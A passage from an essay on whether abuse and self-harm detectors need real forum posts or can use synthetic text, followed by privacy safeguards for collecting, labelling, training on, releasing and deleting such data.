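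Mixing the two kinds of text did not clearly help the strongest detector. Further training on PersonaHate raised the Cardiff detector's average across all four sets from 78.5 to 79.0, but only because it improved on the machine-written set. Its average on the sets written by people fell by almost a point. The Detoxify detector, which had lower scores to begin with, gained two points on those sets.

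These results undermine the claim that a team must scrape new posts to train a detector for familiar kinds of hate. Invented text can also better cover groups that are rarely attacked in real posts. In HateXplain, the ten least frequently attacked groups account for 2.7% of the labels, whereas a developer can generate as many examples about each group as it wants.

### Bullying, suicide and rare threats

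The gap was wider for bullying. In *Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025), a classifier trained on synthetic conversations was 75.8% accurate, against 81.5% for one trained on authentic ones. However, the authentic conversations came from students playing assigned roles, such as bully and victim. The result therefore supports using text written by people rather than by models, but it doesn't support taking posts without asking. The abstract of the paper's first version reported that a mixture did better than authentic text alone, but a later version left mixtures to future work.

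Results for suicidal posts are more encouraging. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2024) took social factors linked to suicide from the psychological literature and prompted language models to write posts about them. They tested classifiers on real Reddit posts. Two classifiers had F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.87 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when trained on real posts, and both scored 0.82 when trained on synthetic posts. The best result, 0.88, came from combining the synthetic posts with 30% of the real training set.

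If that result holds elsewhere, a team could leave out most of the real posts without losing accuracy. But it comes from one Reddit dataset, and the difference between 0.87 and 0.88 is too small to show that a mixture is better. A good average also does not show how the classifiers handled posts that imply suicidal thoughts without stating them. Researchers have begun to generate such posts too, including the DeepSuiMind dataset described in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025).

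Developers have the most reason to invent examples for rare categories. The GermEval 2026 training set had only 27 tweets glorifying violence and 53 calling for subversion of the state. Steigerwald and colleagues generated up to three synthetic tweets for each real one in such categories, 2,634 in all, and their system won all four tasks. But they did not measure what the synthetic tweets contributed, so the win doesn't show that the tweets helped, and they warn that the tweets may have added little. The winning system still scored only 54.84 out of 100 on violence.

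The same entry gives better evidence that a developer needs some labelled examples from the setting where a classifier will be used. Steigerwald and colleagues gave their largest model, with 128 billion parameters, the best prompt they could find. Training it on labelled tweets, about nine in ten of them real, raised its score by an average of 20 points.

### What invented text misses

A language model can write only what its training has prepared it to write. In the posts that Tan and colleagues collected, "CB" often stands for "circuit breaker", Singapore's name for its stay-at-home order in 2020. A developer outside Singapore would be unlikely to ask for posts that use it. A model can write hundreds of sentences around a new phrase, but only after someone has noticed the phrase and supplied it.

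A developer can update an old detector with a small amount of synthetic text, according to an experiment by Zhang, Yang and colleagues. They generated 540 examples about six newer subjects of hate, including the Capitol riot and the war in Ukraine. Training on these examples raised the Cardiff detector's F1 score on real posts about the same subjects from 61.1 to 72.7. Llama 3.1's score rose from 61.0 to 76.7, higher than that of any commercial system in the test. But the models that wrote the examples came out after these events, so their training data probably contained real posts about each one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can invent slang it has never encountered.

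Generated text can also get the severity of a message wrong. Tan and colleagues tried 22 ways of using language models to rewrite distressed posts for other settings, and only three met their standards for preserving severity, avoiding traces of the source and following the required format. They excluded any method that an automated judge found to distort severity in more than 5% of cases, but their own check by hand found about twice that rate. A team that relies on software to check invented posts about self-harm may therefore miss many that turn a crisis into mild sadness.

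Different models distort abuse in different ways. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic bullying conversations with role-play by teenagers. The three models tested all reproduced the broad pattern, including the imbalance of power between bully and victim. But GPT-4o toned down the harmful content, Grok-2 exaggerated the aggression, and Llama blurred the differences between the roles. Using several models may balance some of these errors, but it cannot correct an error they all share. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, warns that synthetic abuse can carry or amplify the biases of the model that wrote it.

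Paid writers are better placed to supply dialect, but their text has its own peculiarities. On the Arabic prompts, a simple program that counts words and fragments of words scored 0.93 at separating safe from unsafe, close to the best model's 0.95. This suggests that vocabulary distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones more clearly than it would in real messages. The hate speech category also contains no harmless prompts, so a classifier could easily learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. Zaghouani and colleagues tested their classifiers only on prompts from the same collection, which would not reveal either problem.

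Their results also show that commissioning more text may not be enough. The best model scored 0.92 at identifying the type of harm in Egyptian Arabic but only 0.69 in Moroccan, although the collection has slightly more Moroccan prompts. Zaghouani and colleagues think the underlying model's original training included too little North African Arabic. That is a reason to train on more ordinary Moroccan text, which need not come from people who are being abused or in crisis.

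### Toxic text in pretraining

Some developers may also need abusive text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Developers often filter toxic pages out of pretraining text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering makes the finished model harder to control.

Researchers trained small models with a billion parameters on the same amount of clean web text, about 20 billion word fragments, and added different amounts of text from 4chan. They then used steering, a technique that finds the patterns of activity inside a model that accompany toxic text and pushes the model away from them as it writes. If a model has seen few toxic examples, its pattern for toxicity may overlap with patterns for unrelated ideas, so pushing against it does more damage. With more examples, the pattern becomes easier to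 separate.

Before steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. Weak steering reduced the 4chan model's score to 16.3 but the clean model's only to 36.3, with little loss of general ability in either. Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's score to 2.6 and the clean model's to 19.8, but made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit began to shrink when the share of 4chan text exceeded 10%.

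The benefit also depended on how the developers corrected the model afterwards. The 4chan text lowered toxicity from 38.9 to 27.5 when they used a common method that trains on preferred and rejected answers, but made almost no difference when they trained on example answers alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests why filtering might work for some subjects and not others. Removing text about biological threats can keep a model from acquiring specialised knowledge, whereas toxicity may not depend on such knowledge.

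The experiment by Li and colleagues is good evidence that removing all toxic text doesn't necessarily make a model safer. It is much weaker evidence that the toxic text has to be real, because they compared 4chan posts only with clean text, not with synthetic abuse. There is some reason to think invented text could also work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models more than just removing discussion of badly behaved ones. But those documents didn't cover how people abuse each other.

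Even if real toxic text proves necessary, that would not justify the dataset in the running example. Li and colleagues used general forum abuse totalling about two billion word fragments, and their results do not depend on any particular person's post or on a target's name. They also did not study posts about self-harm.

### Real posts behind the invented ones

Replacing real posts with generated text only partly avoids the problem of consent, because language models learned to write abuse and distress partly from posts that people wrote. A team that generates text relies on someone else's earlier decision to use those posts. But generating text does not expose anyone again unless the model repeats something from its training, so it is an improvement on scraping and publishing more posts.

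Invented text is more closely linked to real people when researchers base it on particular posts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues took their characters from the same archive of 4chan posts that Li and colleagues used, though they did not train their detector on the posts themselves. Human reviewers gave the character descriptions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original posts. This makes the text realistic, but it also means that software profiled hundreds of thousands of real, if anonymous, people.

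Synthetic posts may also reproduce real posts used as examples in the prompt. Steigerwald and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 five real tweets per category, which was almost a fifth of the real tweets in the category that had only 27. The team removed duplicates, but a lightly reworded tweet could get through such a check, and someone might still find the original by searching. Anyone who publishes synthetic posts should compare them with the prompt examples and discard close matches, or write the prompt examples from scratch.

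Commissioned text moves some of the burden from people who were never asked to people who agreed to bear it. Zaghouani and colleagues limited the length of sessions, let writers skip prompts or leave, and gave them someone to talk to. These measures matter because composing threats or messages about suicide for six weeks may be harder than reading them. If a model writes the text, nobody has to compose it, but people still have to read it to check it. In every human check for PersonaHate, three people reviewed each of the 400 samples.

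### Which tasks need real posts

Real posts are most clearly needed for testing. A test on invented text mostly measures how well a classifier recognises invented text. The drop from 88.9 on machine-written hate to an average of 73.7 on human-written hate illustrates this. Zhang, Yang and colleagues say that their data should not replace test sets written by people. Tests for a chatbot should use messages to chatbots rather than forum posts.

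Testing needs far fewer posts than training. If a classifier misses about 10% of messages from people in distress, a random sample of 400 such messages is enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. Checking each dialect or age group separately would take more. But a team can realistically ask a few hundred people for consent, so the need for real posts in testing is not by itself a reason to go without it. Donors may differ from other writers, which is a reason to recruit them from several places.

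Whether other text can replace real posts in training depends on the task. A team that wants to detect hatred of well-known groups should start with generated and commissioned text, and add real posts only for the kinds of message its system misses in tests. Threats against named people are less studied, but recipients could supply some examples with the names removed, and paid writers could produce others.

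Real posts probably add most to training when the task is detecting self-harm, because so much depends on slang and on what people leave unsaid. Even for this task, the Reddit experiment suggests that a team could generate much of its training set. The team in the running example could begin with donated posts and phrases that practitioners suggest, then ask the forum's moderators about a sample of perhaps 1,000 posts. Collecting the other 9,000 would be justified only if adding real posts was still improving the classifier's performance on real messages.

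## Safeguards from collection to deletion

Even if the team needs only 1,000 real forum posts, it has to protect them at every stage, from planning the collection to deleting the last copy. No single measure covers every stage. Masking names, for instance, does not protect the worker who has to read the posts.

### Before collection

The team should first write down what the classifier is for, who will use it and which uses the team prohibits, such as screening job applicants. Reviewers can hold the team to this statement later, but it binds nobody else until the team puts the same limits into a contract.

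Under the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Oh and colleagues consider this effectively mandatory for AI research on social media. The assessment describes who will handle the data and how, explains why the project needs it, and lists the risks with measures against them. For example, a labeller might recognise a friend, so the project might mask place names before labelling starts. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead.

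Oh and colleagues want researchers to update the assessment whenever the project changes, for example if they planned to train a classifier and then decide to publish its training data. The main weakness is that researchers assess their own project. In its draft on scraping, the EDPB (2026) suggests publishing the assessment, which would at least let forum members check it.

The EDPB also expects precise collection criteria. The team could take only opening posts from the last three years and skip images, profile pages and any section that requires a login. Excluding children's posts is harder because many young people don't give their age, and guessing it would mean profiling every member. The team can leave out a teenagers' section and any post whose writer mentions being under 18, but some children's posts will probably remain, so the team should protect the whole set accordingly.

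### Collection and storage

The team needs to keep the web address of each forum post so it can check later whether the writer has deleted the post. But if the addresses are stored next to the text, anyone who steals the file can use them to find the writers' accounts. The team should give each post a random code and store the list that links codes to addresses separately. The EDPB's research draft suggests that a trusted third party could manage this separation. Someone who stole only the text could still try to find the posts by searching for their wording.

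The team may also need to know which posts have the same author, because a classifier will appear more accurate than it is if it is tested on people whose other posts it was trained on. The team can sort the authors into training and test groups first, then delete the usernames.

The law requires security measures that suit the risk. Oh and colleagues recommend encrypting the data in storage and in transit, and giving access only to people who need it for their work.

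Masking is less reliable than it looks. Tan and colleagues masked names but then restored the text of posts from public datasets, because they trusted earlier publishers to have cleaned it. A team that inherits posts should check them again. *RSD-15K* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting suicide risk on Reddit, claims that nobody can be re-identified once usernames, post identifiers and other metadata are removed. This is hard to believe, because the dataset is organised by user and people can easily find posts by searching for their wording.

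Some posts are too dangerous to publish even with names masked. Zhang and colleagues left 87 doxxing posts out of the public version of ALTO. They had labelled 64 of these as threats to reveal private details and only 21 as actually revealing them. A narrower rule would have let other developers use most of the threats, but a threat to publish a woman's address may itself identify her. Zhang and colleagues still used doxxing posts in their own training experiments, so a classifier could learn from these posts without strangers being able to download them.

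### Labelling

Reading threats and accounts of self-harm for hours can distress the people who label them. The simplest protection is to give them less to read. Zhang and colleagues collected 19,136 items but asked people to label only 3,022. They used software to choose items that differed from each other or that a model classified with low confidence, because labels on easy cases do little to improve a model.

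Tan and colleagues reduced the reading much further. Six practitioners each labelled the same 30 messages, and software that imitated their judgements labelled the 10,003 in the benchmark. This made the labelling less accurate, as the software scored about 0.7 out of 1 when tested against the practitioners' own labels.

People who read abusive posts for research need limits on their exposure and the freedom to stop. The labellers of *AustroTox* (2024), a dataset of comments from an Austrian newspaper's forum, worked for about 1.5 to 3 hours and could stop without consequences. This matters because most were master's students on related courses, who might otherwise have worried that stopping would affect their marks. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of suicide risk, practising psychiatrists decided how much to read in each sitting and could use their institution's support services. Any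 team can let readers set their own pace, including the many that can't recruit psychiatrists.

Labellers can also endanger the people they read about. The labellers for *Still Not Quite There!* (2024), a study of depression and anxiety on Reddit, saw only posts without identifying details and promised not to identify or contact the writers. The team in the running example should also tell labellers what to do if they recognise someone (perhaps stop reading) or if a recent post suggests that its writer is in immediate danger (perhaps alert the forum's moderators).

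### Training

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a post, including passages that other members quoted in their replies. This makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out.

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one post can affect a model. Training involves randomness, so the same data can produce different models. A training method has ε-differential privacy if, for any set of possible models, adding or removing one post changes the probability of getting a model in that set by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is at most about 1.1, so the finished model reveals almost nothing about whether the post was in the data. If ε is 8, the factor can be nearly 3,000, and the guarantee means little by itself. Practical methods usually also allow a tiny chance that the limit fails.

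To train a model with differential privacy, developers limit how far each post can move the model's parameters and add random noise to every update. The noise lowers accuracy. Oh and colleagues say the loss is minimal for models with fewer than 100 million parameters, which are typical for classification, and acceptable for models the size of BERT. They say earlier work has shown that the method can run on large language models, but that work did not examine the quality of the resulting models.

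Even a small average loss of accuracy could matter for the self-harm classifier, because noise hides patterns that appear in only a few posts. If five people call their scars a "barcode", a strict limit on each post's influence may stop the model from learning the phrase. Slang like this is the main reason for using real posts. The privacy guarantee is also weaker for anyone who wrote several of the posts. If the method protects each post at a given ε, the limit on privacy loss is 20 times as high for someone who wrote 20 posts.

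Differential privacy is probably not worth its drawbacks for a classifier that stays on the team's own servers and returns only a score. It is easier to justify if the team wants to publish the model's parameters. In that case, the team should also test whether training data can be extracted from the model. It could add an invented sentence containing a random number to the training data, then check whether the trained model assigns that number a higher probability than other random numbers. If it does, the model has memorised the sentence and may have memorised real posts too.

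### Quoting posts in a paper

The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, an academic meeting on abusive language, recommends that researchers invent examples instead of quoting posts word for word. An invented example should keep the grammar, vocabulary, aggression and meaning of the original. The workshop allows researchers to quote a post if its writer consents, but asks them to consider whether they need to. It also recommends that they include a content warning, put asterisks in the middle of slurs, and use no more examples than necessary.

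Suppose a harassing post (also invented) reads, "Every parent at Elmwick Primary should know Ms Tarrow is a liar. See you in the car park Friday." The team could print, "Those families deserve to hear what a fraud that teacher is. I'll be at the gates on Monday." The new version keeps the accusation and the veiled threat, but it removes the names of the teacher and school and shares no searchable phrase with the original.

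Since Reagle could trace some reworded posts, the team should search for its own reworded version before printing it. It should also run the classifier on the new wording, because the team's paper would mislead readers if the classifier flagged the original but missed the reworded version. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) quotes a few harmless comments partly because exact wording can change a model's output. The workshop also warns that researchers may invent examples that happen to support their argument, and suggests asking colleagues to check them.

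Studies still differ in how they quote posts. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility to AI on Reddit, paraphrases every example and omits the names of the forums. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, prints some short comments verbatim without identifiers, but acknowledges that readers may be able to find them and avoids especially sensitive or threatening ones.

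The workshop's policy covers papers and presentations. A team could follow it by inventing the examples in its paper and still publish a link to thousands of verbatim posts.

### Ways to release the dataset

A team that releases posts as an open download does not know who has them. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (2025) reports that many mental health datasets from social media are openly available, while clinical datasets are rarely public because they are so sensitive. This is odd, since a woman may tell a support forum things she would never tell her doctor.

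Click-through conditions require users to accept rules before they download data. Zhang and colleagues chose this approach for ALTO, whose users must agree to use the data for its intended purpose and not to train harmful generative models on it. This makes the rules clear to honest users and keeps the data easy to obtain, but it does little to stop anyone willing to lie.

Under vetted access, someone checks who is requesting the data and why. Applicants for *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a benchmark built from psychiatric records, must state their affiliation and intended use, and agree not to identify anyone or pass the data on. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a set of Chinese group chats, is open only to accredited mental health and suicide prevention institutions that accept a duty of confidentiality. Such rules shut out independent researchers and slow everyone else down, so they are easier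 to justify for a self-harm dataset than for one of ordinary insults.

In a secure environment, approved researchers analyse the posts on a computer the host controls but cannot take copies away. This offers the strongest protection against leaks, but somebody has to pay for it and check what researchers take out. A model trained there could still contain memorised posts after it is taken out. If other researchers only want to test their classifiers, the team could run the tests and send back the scores, so no outsider sees any posts.

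Tan and colleagues plan access conditions for VEILED-SH that forbid identifying or monitoring people. Withholding the source material protects people whose posts a language model rewrote, but it gives much less protection to people whose forum posts keep their original wording, because the benchmark already contains nearly everything they wrote. ALTO removes the most dangerous posts but lets anyone who accepts the conditions download the rest. For the forum posts in the running example, a secure environment would be better than either arrangement.

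Some researchers share only post IDs or a download script. *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of memes about suicide, offers approved academics its labels and a script that fetches the images from Reddit. With this approach, posts that have been deleted can't be downloaded later, but the IDs still lead to the posters' accounts. *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shares only IDs for Reddit posts about mental health, but the full text of Facebook posts in which parents share details about their children. The children did not write those posts, which is a reason to protect them at least as well as the Reddit users.

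### Enforcing a ban on misuse

If someone ignored ALTO's conditions and trained a model to write abuse, Zhang and colleagues would struggle to find out, because a model's output rarely shows what it was trained on. They would then have to identify the developer, prove that the developer had accepted the conditions, and perhaps sue in another country over a loss that is hard to value. ALTO's CC BY licence makes enforcement harder because it lets people pass the data on, and someone who gets a copy that way may never see the conditions. Tan and colleagues concede that their own conditions "cannot eliminate misuse".

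A ban is easier to enforce when the team knows who has the data. The team can complain to the university of a researcher who breaks the ban and refuse that researcher further access. It could also put a different invented post in each recipient's copy, so that if the dataset appeared online, the post would show whose copy had leaked.

Criminal law can apply even to people who never signed a data-use agreement. In the UK, section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified personal data without the consent of the responsible controller, subject to some defences. The EDPB's suggested safeguards for research include legal and contractual penalties for attempted re-identification. Such penalties deter researchers who could lose their careers more than they deter anonymous harassers.

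The classifier can be misused too. *A computational linguistic study of personal recovery in bipolar disorder* (2019) omits methods for detecting mental illness because health insurers might use them to screen applicants. That precaution is less effective now that an insurer could ask a general-purpose language model to do the same job. But the team can still offer its own classifier only as a hosted service and refuse such customers.

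### Deletions, versions and an end date

Deleting a forum post does not affect researchers' copies, so the team should check the original web addresses every month, remove any post that has disappeared, and release a new version of the dataset. If the team holds the only copy or runs a secure environment where researchers use the data, the deletion applies to everyone. If it has sent copies to approved researchers, their contracts can require them to switch to the new version.

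Under the GDPR, a controller that erases someone's data must tell each recipient of that data, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A team that offers its dataset as an open download has no list of recipients to tell.

Releasing a new version can also expose people, because anyone who has both the old and new files can compare them and find exactly the posts that their writers wanted removed. The team should therefore withdraw old versions and say how many posts it removed without listing them. Researchers should report which version they used, because removing posts may slightly change their results.

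The team also needs to set a date for deleting the data. The GDPR requires controllers to delete personal data or make it anonymous when they no longer need it, although research can justify keeping it longer. Oh et al. suggest, for example, keeping processed datasets for five years and raw downloads for two, with software that deletes them automatically. Contracts should require recipients to delete their copies by the same date and confirm that they have.

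### Models that have already learned from a post

Since developers cannot easily delete a post from a trained model, they may filter the model's output instead. This only hides the data, and anyone who has the model's parameters can remove the filter.

The reliable solution is to train the model again without the post. This takes a great deal of computing for a large language model but often little for a classifier. Steigerwald and colleagues trained 469 models for a single competition. The team could retrain its classifier once or twice a year and leave out every post deleted since the last version. Retraining is also manageable for a guard model fine-tuned from an existing language model, because the team only has to repeat the fine-tuning.

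Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular data without full retraining. One method divides the data among several smaller models and combines their outputs. Deleting a post then requires retraining only one of them, but each model learns from less data. Other methods adjust the parameters of the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the post. Their success is hard to prove because a model may stop repeating a passage but still retain it. The most direct check is to compare the result with a model retrained without the post, but this requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. The EDPB treats guaranteed deletion by unlearning as a possible future development.

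None of these methods helps once strangers have downloaded the model, because the team cannot recall those copies even if it publishes a corrected version. The team should therefore decide whether to release the model's parameters as carefully as it decides whether to release the posts.

### What is compulsory and what researchers do

The table gives the position in the EU. Where it mentions guidance from the EDPB, that guidance is partly still in draft.

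| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | What it leaves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Unplanned harm | The team judges itself | Legal duty if the risk is likely to be high |
| Narrow criteria | Needless collection, especially from children | Children who do not give their age | Legal duty to collect only what is necessary; EDPB guidance on exclusions |
| Separate identifiers, masking, encryption | Theft and easy recognition | Searchable wording | Legal duty to take suitable measures |
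| Limits and support for labellers | Distress | Some exposure | Employers' legal duty to employees; ethical guidance for others |
| Deduplication, differential privacy, extraction tests | Memorisation | Rare failures and lower accuracy | Mostly voluntary; EDPB expects testing if a developer calls a model anonymous |
| Invented examples | Tracing quotations | Posts in the dataset itself | Ethical guidance |
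| Vetted access or secure environment | Copying and misuse | Dishonest insiders | Often voluntary, but open release may be unlawful |
| Erasure on request | Continued use | Unknown copies and trained models | Legal duty with exceptions |
| End date | Forgotten copies | Open downloads | Legal duty to limit storage; the team sets the date |

Many mental health researchers cite a 2017 ethical protocol by Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze. According to *Understanding who uses Reddit*, current guidelines, including this protocol, accept research without explicit consent if it protects users' anonymity. A team that publishes exact posts has trouble meeting that condition, even if it removes every username.

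Published papers suggest that many teams skip these safeguards or fail to report them. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, examined 135 datasets of hate speech and other abuse. Only 14 papers reported ethics approval or an exemption, and another 27 discussed ethics without saying whether anyone had reviewed the work. Twenty-one papers mentioned anonymisation and 11 mentioned possible misuse. *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health* (2024) found that about half of the papers it examined did not report on informed consent and accountability. Datasets built from online media also typically lacked information about storage and security. Both audits cover only what researchers reported, so some teams may have done more.

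Asking researchers to report their safeguards has a limited effect. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined research involving crowd-workers published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2020, 18% of the papers discussed ethics review and 12% disclosed what they paid workers. The next year, the conference introduced a checklist that asked about both. Far more papers then disclosed pay, but the number mentioning ethics review did not rise significantly. One possible reason is that researchers can look up what they paid after a project ends, but by then it is too late to ask for a review.
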